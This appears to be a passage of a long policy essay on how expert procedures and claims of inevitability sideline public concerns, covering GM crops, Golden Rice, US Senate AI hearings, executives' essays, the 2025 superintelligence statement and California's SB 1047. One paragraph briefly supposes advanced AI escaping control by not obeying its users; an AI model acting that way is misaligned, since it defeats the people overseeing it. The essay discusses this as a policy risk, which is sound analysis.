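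Christina Brandt, a historian at Jena, describes a less noticeable kind of exclusion in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025). In the 1960s, leading scientists often talked about cloning and genetically improving people. The Nobel laureate Hermann Muller wanted to copy people like Einstein and Lincoln. When members of the public worried about the same prospects in the late 1970s, molecular biologists criticized them for confusing fact with fiction. The biologists were right that nobody could yet do these things. But the public had taken the idea from scientists, and was asking whether anyone should want to do them. That question did not depend on whether they were possible yet.

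### Genetically modified crops and the deficit model

The scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference did not consider the release of modified organisms outside the laboratory, because they did not think they could assess the risks reliably. *CRISPR Democracy*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by Sheila Jasanoff and two other scholars of science policy, describes the later fight over genetically modified (GM) crops as citizens reopening everything that Asilomar had excluded. This overstates the connection, since few of the protesters can have had the conference in mind, but they raised much the same subjects.

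American GM soybeans began arriving in Europe in 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. A 1990 law required European officials to assess whether a modified organism would harm human health or the environment, but not to consider whether anybody needed it, who would own the seed, or who would profit.

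Supporters of GM crops often explained opposition by what scholars call the *deficit model*, the assumption that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge and that better information would win them over. In 1995, for example, Berg and Singer blamed "widespread scientific illiteracy" for rules that were stricter for genetically engineered plants than for conventionally bred ones. They complained that famous chefs who rejected engineered foods happily served foods produced by less predictable breeding. *Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress*, an overview on an internet forum, attributes most opposition to misinformation. It cites surveys in which 39 percent of American adults thought GM ingredients made food less healthy, while 88 percent of the members of a large scientific society thought GM food was safe.

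Some evidence supports this view. In a 1996 survey, only about a third of Europeans knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2019 that the most extreme opponents of GM food in their samples knew the least about genetics but thought they knew the most. The scientists also appear to be right about health. The US National Academies reviewed the research in 2016 and found no good evidence that GM crops then on sale were less safe to eat than other crops.

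The sociologist Brian Wynne became the deficit model's leading critic after studying sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwest England. Radioactive rain from the Chernobyl accident fell on their hills in 1986, and government scientists said that restrictions on selling sheep would last three weeks. The restrictions lasted for years, and on a few farms until 2012. The scientists had based their prediction on how cesium behaves in clay, but the hills were acid peat, where grass kept absorbing it. They also proposed remedies that made no sense to experienced hill farmers. Wynne concluded that the farmers distrusted the scientists because they had seen them be confidently wrong, not because they misunderstood radiation.

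Wynne concluded more generally that people who hear an official assurance judge the institution as well as the facts. They ask whether it admits uncertainty, whom it serves and how it has behaved before. Teaching them more science does not answer these questions. Wynne also noticed that officials who stopped blaming public ignorance tended to blame another deficit, such as a lack of trust.

The small effect of knowledge on attitudes fits his view. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found a weak positive correlation between how much people know about science and how favorably they view it. A public much better informed about genetics would therefore probably be only a little more favorable to GM food.

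### What the focus groups asked

Claire Marris, Wynne and two colleagues tested the deficit model in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001), a study that the European Commission paid for. They held 55 focus groups with members of the public in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They then compared the participants' views with what officials, scientists, companies, campaigners and others in the policy debate believed about the public.

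Researchers found ten beliefs about the public that were common among policy makers and mistaken, or at least badly oversimplified. Policy makers believed, for example, that people were ignorant of the facts, demanded zero risk, had lost their trust because of BSE, fell for sensational media stories, and selfishly ignored the needs of poor countries. The study's participants knew little genetics and admitted it, but few of their objections depended on mistakes about genetics. They also took it for granted that nothing in life is free of risk.

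People in five countries asked remarkably similar questions about GM crops. They asked why anyone needed the crops, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them, and why nobody had told them before the products reached the shops. They also asked whether regulators could control large companies and who would be responsible if something went wrong. Many drew on experiences, including BSE, in which officials had given assurances and later withdrawn them. They saw BSE as typical of how institutions behave.

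Focus groups can show how people reason together, but not how many people reason that way. Wynne had argued against the deficit model for a decade before he helped to test it, so he was hardly neutral. Some of the participants' questions did concern risk, such as those about long-term effects and what experts might not know, and regulators could have tried to answer them within their existing rules.

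### What the law let governments say

From late 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose rules generally let a government restrict food imports for health reasons only after a scientific assessment of the risk. In 2006 a panel ruled that the EU had delayed approvals without justification and that bans in six countries were not based on adequate risk assessments.

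Rules that give weight to health risks but not to objections about corporate control push people to misstate their reasons. A minister whose voters disliked corporate control of seed gained nothing by saying so, but a health claim might delay a product for years. Campaigners had the same incentive, and the debate filled with health scares, which were the weakest part of the case against GM crops. Their opponents could then refute the scares and treat the whole matter as closed.

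In 2015 the European Union let member states ban the growing of an approved GM crop for reasons other than health risks, including its social and economic effects. Seventeen countries soon banned such crops throughout their territory. Some governments may have been glad to drop an unpopular product, but given the number of bans, governments seem to have been citing health when they had other objections. Norway had avoided this problem since 1993 through a law requiring regulators to consider whether a modified organism benefits society and contributes to sustainable development.

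There are good reasons not to copy Norway. A regulator that can reject a product because nobody needs it has a great deal of power and little evidence to guide its decisions, and established producers would lobby it to keep out competitors. The dairy farmers who had margarine dyed pink would gladly have argued that nobody needed it. Risk assessment at least produces findings that the losing side can check.

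### Golden Rice and the cost of waiting

Supporters of GM crops also had an excluded concern, the harm of doing without the crops. In 2000 the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced Golden Rice, which was engineered to produce beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization estimates that a lack of vitamin A blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within twelve months of losing their sight. Greenpeace and other groups opposed Golden Rice because they saw it as a way of making GM crops respectable.

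In 2014, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman tried to quantify the delay in approving Golden Rice. They reasoned that a government that turned down such a beneficial crop must have perceived a cost at least as large as the benefit. For India, they calculated a perceived cost of at least $199 million a year over a decade, which they took as a measure of the opposition's power. They estimated that the delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years.

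The calculation assumes that Golden Rice was ready and only politics held it back. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover dispute this in their work on the Philippines, where the rice came closest to being grown by farmers. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and an improved one did not appear until 2005. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute acknowledged that its leading variety yielded less than ordinary rice, so breeders had to switch to another. Meanwhile, vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children fell from about 40 percent in 2003 to 15 percent in 2008 without Golden Rice. If Stone and Glover are right, opponents caused a much smaller part of the delay than Wesseler and Zilberman supposed.

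Opponents caused some of the delay in growing Golden Rice, a genetically modified (GM) crop. Protesters destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013, which delayed tests that might have answered their doubts. The Philippine government approved commercial growing in 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in 2024 in a case that Greenpeace and others had brought. In 2016, more than a hundred Nobel laureates signed a letter that Roberts, who had attended the Asilomar conference, helped organize. The signers asked how many poor people had to die before the campaign against Golden Rice counted as a "crime against humanity". They said little about why anyone might distrust the companies behind GM crops.

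An audit in 2000 found that as many as 70 patents might cover Golden Rice, and the inventors had to negotiate free licenses for poor farmers before they could give the rice away. Critics who asked who controlled GM seed were therefore raising a practical problem that the inventors themselves had to solve. The participants in Marris's focus groups also cared about hunger. Many doubted that companies would develop crops for people who could not pay, but Golden Rice was an exception because it came from publicly funded scientists, and participants might have been willing to consider it on its merits.

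### Why measurable risks got through

In both disputes over genes, experts accepted that health risks deserved attention and set about measuring them. They put off questions of need, ownership and control, or treated the people who asked them as ignorant or hostile to science. The dispute over the tomato harvester fits this pattern only loosely, because the pickers were not claiming a health risk. The cost of a ton of tomatoes was measured instead, and the measurement that would have helped the workers, of what their employers could afford to pay them, had no effect on policy.

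Experts have innocent reasons for this preference. They know how to measure an infection rate, and the law often gives them authority only over risks of that kind. The concerns they agreed to consider were also sometimes the most urgent. If a modified microbe had caused an epidemic in 1976, few people would now blame the scientists at Asilomar for neglecting patents.

The charge of opposing progress did less to exclude concerns than these procedures did. Winner reported the charge without showing that it decided anything, and at Asilomar the organizers' control of the program was enough to keep concerns out. The deficit model mattered more than the charge because it gave officials a reason not to ask people what they objected to. When Marris and her colleagues asked, they found that the objections were mostly questions about institutions, which European law had no procedure for answering.

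## Claims of inevitability in AI policy

At Asilomar the organizers set the agenda, and in Europe the law limited which objections to GM crops officials could consider. The US Senate had no such rules for AI when it began holding hearings on the subject in 2023, so senators' own assumptions about the technology had more influence over what they discussed. To identify those assumptions, Leach studied all six hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of recorded testimony on subjects from general principles to election deepfakes.

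### Who testified

In one passage Leach puts the technology industry's share of the witnesses at ten of sixteen. Her appendix, however, lists 21 people. Sorted by the labels she gives them, they are:

| Affiliation | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry, with another affiliation or a former tie | 5 |
| Universities, with no industry tie listed | 4 |
| News and broadcasting companies or their trade groups | 3 |
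| State government | 1 |

Only 38 percent of the witnesses spoke purely as members of the industry. Including everyone with ties to it brings the total to 13 of 21, or 14 with David Evan Harris, whose former job at Meta the appendix omits. But witnesses with ties to the industry did not necessarily advocate for it. Helen Toner had sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and William Saunders had resigned from OpenAI because he was worried about safety.

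More seriously, nobody on the list testified for a union or an environmental group. But Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited union and civil rights leaders as well as executives to a series of private forums on AI in late 2023.

### Three assumptions

Leach grouped passages of testimony, each one to six lines long, by theme. She took her approach from Winner and from Steven Lukes, a political theorist who extended Bachrach and Baratz's work to include power over people's beliefs about their own interests. She looked particularly for assumptions that drew on old ideas of technological progress or on the industry's version of the public interest.

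She found that participants assumed that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies were building it to serve American values, which she calls AI nationalism.

Leach noticed that senators tended to drop the industry's qualifications about AI's benefits. In May 2023 Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not do so. In July Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Stuart Russell, who had signed the letter asking for a pause, made the largest promise. He valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more, which Leach calculated was 222 times the value of the US stock market.

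Russell did not explain the number to the senators, but he had reached a similar one in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. If AI gave everyone in the world the living standard of a developed country, it would add roughly $675 trillion a year to world output. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that income is worth about $13.5 quadrillion today. He called the sum "a huge magnet" pulling people toward the technology. He evidently believed that developers could agree to stop for a while despite this enormous incentive.

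Leach doubts that the promised benefits will arrive. She describes AI models as machines that copy patterns without learning or knowing anything, and writes that the technology will never live up to the claims made for it. Much of this is now out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November the company showed that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, some of which appeared to bind to their targets in laboratory tests. Her complaint that the senators hardly asked who would benefit still stands. The new results don't strengthen the case for inevitability, because a more capable technology gives people more reason to build it and, if it is dangerous, more reason to hold it back.

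### Four speakers on inevitability

Leach illustrates the assumption of inevitability with four speakers, including Senator Cory Booker and William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia. Booker said at the first hearing that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Dally said at the third that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because people could send AI software anywhere in the world "at the press of a button". He was right about software that developers have already published. But training a new model takes thousands of chips, which Nvidia sells and which have to be physically shipped.

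Leach acknowledges that Altman never called AI inevitable. She infers that he believes it is because he said OpenAI could either release its systems gradually or build a very powerful one in secret and drop it "on the world all at once", and didn't mention the possibility of not building it. This is a fair reading of his omission, but at the same hearing Altman also asked the senators for an agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw the license.

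Leach's fourth speaker is Blumenthal, who said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". She concludes that because he believed AI's development was inevitable, he thought Congress could not slow it or meaningfully shape it. The rest of his record doesn't support that conclusion. By September 2023 he was circulating a framework that would have required licenses for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. At the last hearing, a year later, he told two witnesses that their testimony had "assured us that the horse was not out of the barn", according to Hendrix's transcript. He probably thought a pause was politically hopeless but other limits were still possible.

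Leach coded the hearings alone, and a second reader might have sorted the passages differently. She gives no counts, so readers can't tell how often inevitability came up or how often somebody contradicted it. She also describes the assumptions as ideas that industry witnesses introduced and senators took up, but Booker talked about the genie four months before Dally did. Senators may have already picked up the belief from newspapers, their staff or earlier fights over social media. The hearings are also weak evidence about Congress as a whole, because they come from a single subcommittee whose leaders chose most of the witnesses.

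### Unstoppable and fragile

The contradiction Leach finds in the industry's testimony, that AI is unstoppable yet too fragile for much regulation, arises partly because she combines statements by several people, who aren't responsible for one another's claims. Dally talked about the genie, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress not to hinder innovation, and Altman worried about rules that would stop smaller companies and open-source researchers.

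Dally did say something close to both, since he also told the senators to be careful about "preserving the U.S. lead". His two remarks are consistent if he meant that AI is certain to spread around the world but the United States could lose its lead. Altman's concern also makes sense if he thought that AI was coming and heavy rules would leave it to a few large companies. On these readings, both men considered the arrival of AI inevitable but thought that some countries or companies could lose their share of it.

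This removes the contradiction in the witnesses' testimony, but it also means they can no longer argue that regulation is pointless. If rules can change which country leads or which companies survive, they can change who builds AI and probably when. The witnesses would then have to show that a particular rule would slow Americans more than their rivals, and that the loss would outweigh whatever harm the rule prevents. Rijul Gupta, the head of a company that detects deepfakes, warned the senators against copying China's state-driven approach and praised the American market-driven one. He also said that something needed to be done, a position compatible with many possible rules.

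### National AI strategies

Governments had been making similar claims for years before the hearings. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) analyzes the themes of 14 documents that the governments of China, the United States, France and Germany issued between 2017 and 2021. All four governments made much the same argument, that AI was inevitable, that international competition made it necessary, that its effects were uncertain, and that the country therefore needed strong leadership.

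Bareis and Katzenbach admit that the last part fits "somewhat" awkwardly with the first. A leader who describes AI as a force sweeping over society has little reason to ask for power to steer it. As with the Senate witnesses, the two can be compatible, because a government might be unable to prevent AI but still able to decide what its country uses it for. The four governments planned different uses. Germany concentrated on manufacturing, and France on medicine, the environment and transport. The first Trump administration wanted to remove barriers for American industry. China wanted systems that could sense "group cognition and psychological changes" and help keep society stable.

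Some of the quotations that Bareis and Katzenbach use as evidence of inevitability do not assert it. The Chinese plan forecast that AI would profoundly change the world, and President Trump forecast, more cautiously, that new technologies "could improve virtually every aspect" of people's lives. The passages about competition come closer to asserting inevitability. Germany's high-tech strategy warned that in this phase "the fast beat the slow", and the US Defense Department said that failing to adopt AI would leave it with obsolete systems. But these are arguments about a race, so they depend on what rivals do.

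Bareis and Katzenbach also suggest that such documents help bring about the future they describe. A government that has announced a great AI program and paid for laboratories finds it embarrassing to retreat, so what began as an option becomes a promise and then a requirement. They call this lock-in and present it only as a possibility, since they did not trace the spending. Later American policy gives the idea partial support. Rules on AI were not locked in, since President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety in January 2025. But neither administration proposed that the country should build less. Biden's had planned a national resource to expand AI research, and Trump publicly backed a $500 billion investment led by OpenAI.

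### What AI executives write

Executives are best placed to make a claim of inevitability come true. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, studied two texts by each of seven of them, including Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen and Google's Sundar Pichai. The texts are essays, book chapters and blog posts published between 2017 and 2025. From an initial list of 19 executives and investors, he chose the seven who had written most about AI and society.

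He scored texts by labeling sentences that showed excessive trust in technology, which raised the score, and sentences that challenged that trust, which lowered it. Stronger statements counted double, and he adjusted for length. For example, a 2,000-word essay with six sentences that treated technology as the engine of progress would gain 6 points, because that is three sentences per 1,000 words and each counted double.

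Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of a nearly perfect future with the idea that technology drives progress. This is weaker evidence of claims of inevitability than it seems, because Pérez-Urbina's label for the second idea covers anyone who presents technology as "the essential, primary, or inevitable engine" of progress, and a writer can think technology essential without thinking it unstoppable. His scoring is also harsh on people who work on safety, because it counts proposing a technical remedy for a risk the same as dismissing the risk.

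Pérez-Urbina found that the executives disagreed a good deal and moved further apart after the launch of ChatGPT. Five of the seven scored higher in their later text. In 2020 Pichai explained in an article why Google thought governments needed to regulate AI, and by 2025 he was warning them not to hold back innovation. Pérez-Urbina cautions that, with two texts per person, the change may owe as much to the audience as to a change of mind.

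Despite his doubts about containing AI, Mustafa Suleyman argued in 2024 for technical, legal, cultural and political mechanisms to keep it under society's control. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year, Dario Amodei also made statements against inevitability, including that nothing about AI guarantees a victory for democracy. He wrote that the technology's basic development "seems inevitable" because market forces drive it, unless the risks derail everything, but that "the risks are not predetermined".

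### "Coming regardless"

Amodei's distinction underlies a common argument that people who fear AI make for building it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. The email became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

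Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic describes its strategy as a calculated bet that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the field to others. Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that his company "aims to lead", according to *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing Discussing AI*. Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and founded xAI a few months later. He said he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic.

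Altman, Amodei and Musk all thought it mattered a great deal who built AI, so their reasoning avoids the usual mistake in arguments from inevitability, which is to claim that nothing anyone does matters and then recommend doing something. But their argument works only if a careful newcomer does not bring the danger much closer and stays careful while competing with less careful companies.

The earlier example of two developers roughly illustrates the first problem. Their combined success rate was 0.75 a year, so the average wait was 1.33 years. If a careful third developer joins with a rate of 0.25, the average wait falls to one year. The newcomer has a one-in-four chance of finishing first, but everybody has four months less to prepare. Whether it is better for the newcomer to join depends on how much safer its system would be and on what people would have done with the four months.

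Careful developers can also influence their competitors without finishing first. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of holding back more capable models until it had safety measures to match. Amodei's speech about the policy was the most critical of trust in technology among the texts Pérez-Urbina collected. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within the next eight months, and 16 companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A company with no models of its own would have had less influence. But OpenAI was founded to keep Google from being first, and its release of ChatGPT pushed Google to hurry out a chatbot. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each began partly because their founders distrusted whoever was ahead, and each then added to the competition the others faced.

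"Regardless" can mean regardless of what one company does, or regardless of what anyone does. The companies' argument needs only the narrower claim, which is very plausible. A company that believes only the narrower claim should welcome a limit that also binds its rivals, since such a limit would remove its reason for racing. Amodei's 2026 essay in favor of slowing down is consistent with this. His 2023 warning to Congress that a pause would hand power to adversaries was about an American pause, so it is consistent too if he also wanted the government to seek an agreement with those adversaries. An executive who tells legislators that no agreement is possible is making the broader claim and needs much better evidence.

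### Critics who sound fatalistic

Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in all three texts they compared, including those by people who want AI stopped or remade. On their reading, MIRI believes catastrophe is coming unless governments create a global off-switch, Andreessen believes free markets will bring abundance unless regulators interfere, and DAIR believes AI will deepen inequality unless communities resist.

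Each of these claims contains the word "unless", so it isn't strictly a claim of inevitability. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient unless she takes antibiotics is trying to get her to take them. Oldenburg and Papyshev have a better point in objecting that each camp leaves room for only one remedy. For example, MIRI's account includes little about partial measures that might reduce the danger, and a reader who thinks a global off-switch is impossible may conclude that nothing is worth trying. Such warnings can discourage people almost as much as claims that AI can't be stopped.

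Oldenburg and Papyshev see the same thinking in government policy. They criticize the European Union's AI Act for sorting systems into fixed categories of risk in advance, and President Biden's 2023 order for using the amount of computing in a training run (10<sup>26</sup> operations) as a sign of danger. The criticism is too harsh, because a rule can be based on a forecast without assuming that the future is fixed. The European Commission can amend the Act's list of high-risk uses, and Biden's order let officials revise the threshold. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say they do not know how ideas from the three camps reach policymakers.

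### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. The nonprofit launched the statement on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and more than 71,000 people have signed it.

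Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists an unusual mixture of first signers, including Bengio and Hinton, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and five Nobel laureates. It would be hard to describe all of them as hostile to technology or to their country.

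The signers do not discuss inevitability, but asking for a prohibition makes little sense unless somebody could impose one. They describe superintelligence as a goal that companies have chosen, and the institute wants developers to build AI tools for particular problems in health, energy and education instead. Unlike the genie metaphor, this position distinguishes Dally's published algorithms, which may be impossible to recall, from superintelligence, which nobody has built yet.

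The institute's 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The 2025 demand has no time limit, and it makes developers responsible for showing that they can proceed safely. Russell, who signed both, said the new one was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description understates a text that contains the word "prohibition", though he is right that developers could in principle satisfy the conditions.

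The statement is one sentence long and leaves out who would enforce the prohibition, how inspectors would recognize superintelligence before it existed, and what to do about a country that refused. A person can sign it because she thinks a ban is right, even if she doubts one will happen. It therefore shows that many prominent people refuse to treat superintelligence as settled, but it is not evidence that they can stop it. Neither the United States nor China had adopted such a prohibition by December 2026.

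### Which remedies get a hearing

A legislator who believes that AI is coming whatever she does can still support any remedy that works after it arrives. She can require labels on AI-generated images, punish fraud, or forbid employers to use a biased hiring program. She will see no point in remedies that depend on building fewer systems, delaying them, or not building them at all.

The Senate hearings roughly follow this pattern. Topics in September 2023 included children's privacy and mandatory disclosure of AI-generated content, especially in political ads, according to Hendrix. In July, Blumenthal had asked whether AI companies should have to report incidents, as airlines do, and Bengio answered "Absolutely", according to *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*, published by the senator's office. The pause got a sentence or two. When Congress did pass a law on AI, the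 Take It Down Act of 2025, it dealt with a use of the technology by making it a crime to publish real or fake intimate images of people without their consent.

Licensing is the exception, because requiring a license to develop high-risk AI limits building. It was in Blumenthal's framework and on the agenda for the September hearing, and Altman had asked for it himself. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but Congress did not pass it. Disclosure did little better at the federal level. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government, but it lasted about 15 months.

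Cost could explain much of the pattern without ideas about inevitability. Labeling an image is cheap, while a pause would cost AI companies billions of dollars, and they would lobby against it even if every senator thought it feasible. Talk of inevitability probably makes that lobbying easier, because a senator who rejects a pause as impossible doesn't have to say she considered the danger and decided to accept it.

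Claims of inevitability set back some of the six kinds of concern more than others. Fraud, discrimination and harm to children can get a hearing because a law can deal with them one use at a time, and people who lose their jobs can at least ask for compensation. But rules on how people use a system may come too late to prevent loss of control, if the system does not obey its users. They may also come too late for some kinds of misuse, because nobody can recall an openly released model that helps people make biological weapons. The senators listened respectfully when Bengio told them about loss of control, but they passed over the remedy that he and Russell had signed their names to.

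The local harms of data centers are also a reason to limit their construction, and legislators have been more willing to consider a pause on these grounds. New York's legislators moved toward one in June 2026. They were deciding about particular data centers in their own state, where a developer needs a permit to build and cannot easily claim that a data center will be built whether or not the permit is granted.

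## The charge of opposing progress in AI policy

A legislator who thinks a pause is impossible can still respect the people who ask for one, as Blumenthal did. People who accuse critics of opposing progress attack the critics themselves. Over ten years their wording has changed from "Luddite" to "doomer" and then to "hoax", and their targets have included the heads of some of the largest AI companies. Most of the accusers also offered arguments, some of them good.

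### The Luddite Award

The "alarmists" who won ITIF's award in January 2016 beat nine other nominees with 27 percent of an online vote. The losers included states that limited automatic license plate readers, states that banned red light cameras, a campaign against genetically modified food, and the Federal Communications Commission, for limiting broadband. ITIF had also nominated supporters of a ban on "killer robots", so Hawking appeared twice. A privacy rule and a warning about human extinction have almost nothing in common, so refuting one would not refute the other. In the press, *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* (Bolton, 2016) treated the warnings about AI and the campaign against autonomous weapons as one cause, although they were separate nominees.

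Atkinson, ITIF's president, raised the question of whether Musk and Hawking were personally Luddites and answered, "No, of course not", calling them pioneers of science and technology. ITIF gave them the award because their warnings had helped an "increasingly pervasive neo-Luddite impulse" and might cause AI research to lose funding, preventing gains in productivity, jobs and wages. Atkinson also admitted that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk. Ten days before the nominations came out, Musk and his partners had announced the founding of OpenAI.

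Atkinson's forecast has held up poorly. Fear of what Google might do with AI helped persuade Musk and Altman to start OpenAI, and worries about safety led Amodei and his colleagues to start Anthropic, so the alarm he complained about brought more money into the field. In his announcement, he said little about the danger itself beyond the phrase "sci-fi doomsday scenarios".

### Replies to the pause letter

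In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. They wanted developers to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and they wanted governments to step in if the companies refused. They also wrote that they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

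Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied with a joke in which the Catholic Church in 1440 demands a six-month moratorium on the printing press, in case commoners read the Bible for themselves. Rulers have held back printing to protect their authority, but the joke works as an argument only if AI resembles a printing press. A printing press doesn't pursue goals of its own, and the signers worried that AI might.

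Other critics gave reasons. Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, called the pause a terrible idea because only governments could enforce it. He thought that governments freezing technologies they did not understand would set a bad precedent and damage competition. Bill Gates told Reuters he did not see who could stop or whether every country would agree to. Altman thought the signers had missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. Supporters of the letter could respond to each of these objections and learn something from doing so.

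Some of the harshest replies came from critics of the AI industry. Timnit Gebru of DAIR and three colleagues who had written an earlier paper with her on the dangers of language models objected to the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype". They thought talk of imaginary digital minds was distracting people from exploited workers, copied data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Two and a half years later, a White House adviser accused Anthropic of fearmongering.

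No leading laboratory paused, but the signers' concern gained more support than the pause they proposed. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in July Bengio and Russell testified to the Senate.

### Andreessen's list of enemies

In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, divided people who wanted AI regulated into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after two groups that had supported the American ban on alcohol. The Baptists sincerely believed alcohol was harmful, and the bootleggers made money from the ban. In his view, the AI bootleggers were executives who hoped licensing rules would keep out competitors.

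He went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October. He listed "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle among the movement's enemies, though he added that these were bad ideas and not bad people. He also wrote that slowing AI would cost lives, and that allowing deaths which AI could have prevented was "a form of murder". Because murder is something people commit, this accusation contradicts his distinction between bad ideas and bad people.

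Andreessen makes a serious argument in the manifesto when he points out that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value their inventions create and everybody else gets the rest. The figure comes from the economist William Nordhaus's study of American business from 1948 to 2001. If AI follows the pattern, the public will gain far more from it than investors will. But the figure is an average, and it does not subtract the damage that some inventions did.

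Andreessen's claim about lives depends on weighing the deaths caused by delaying AI against the risk of extinction, but he considered only the deaths and gave no estimate of the extinction risk. By the rough calculation made earlier, cutting the chance of extinction by less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to outweigh the lives lost to a year's delay.

### California's SB 1047

The first big legislative fight over loss of control and catastrophic misuse took place in California. Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model contributed to mass deaths or to at least $500 million in damage.

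Opponents argued that the bill would hurt innovation. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote that it would damage the state's young AI industry and discourage developers from releasing models openly, because they might be held responsible for what others did with them. That was a fair objection to the early drafts, and Wiener narrowed the rules on copies outside a developer's control. Some of the bill's supporters pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's startup, which was relevant but did not answer her point about open models. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", a polite version of the old claim that critics of a technology do not understand it.

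The bill's opponents also spread fears. Wiener accused Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator of telling founders that they could go to prison if their models caused harm. Under the early drafts, people could go to prison only for lying to the state in a sworn safety statement, and legislators later removed that penalty.

Contrary to Andreessen's theory of bootleggers, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, even though they could easily have paid for the safety work and startups that trained cheaper models were exempt. After amendments it had asked for, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill.

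Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected to basing the rule on a model's size and cost, because a small specialized model might be just as dangerous, and because the bill did not distinguish between a model that ran a power grid and one that answered customers' questions. He feared that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He also worried that it would curtail innovation, though he did not accuse anyone of opposing innovation.

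Newsom was right that a model's size is an imperfect sign of danger, and it becomes a worse one as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power. His objection applies better to harms that depend on how people use a model than to loss of control, which the most capable models are most likely to cause. That fall he signed 17 other bills on generative AI, many of them about particular uses such as deepfakes. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill by Wiener that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require audits.

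### The case for waiting

The economist John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution made a general argument against acting early in *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax*, an essay from the same month as the veto. He wrote that nobody had correctly foreseen the social and political effects of the printing press, the steam engine or the internet, so people who write rules for AI in advance will probably guard against the wrong dangers. Governments made cars and airplanes safer by responding to problems as they appeared, and Cochrane wanted them to treat AI the same way. He also worried that regulators might serve large companies or use their powers to control speech.

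Cochrane's argument is strong for most present harms. A government can correct a biased hiring program after the first complaints, and those complaints will help it write a better rule. The argument is much weaker for irreversible harms, such as those that could follow the release of a model that helps people make a biological weapon. It also creates a problem for Cochrane, because if nobody can foresee what a technology will do, he cannot foresee that governments will be able to fix its harms afterward.

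### From Paris to "fear-mongering"

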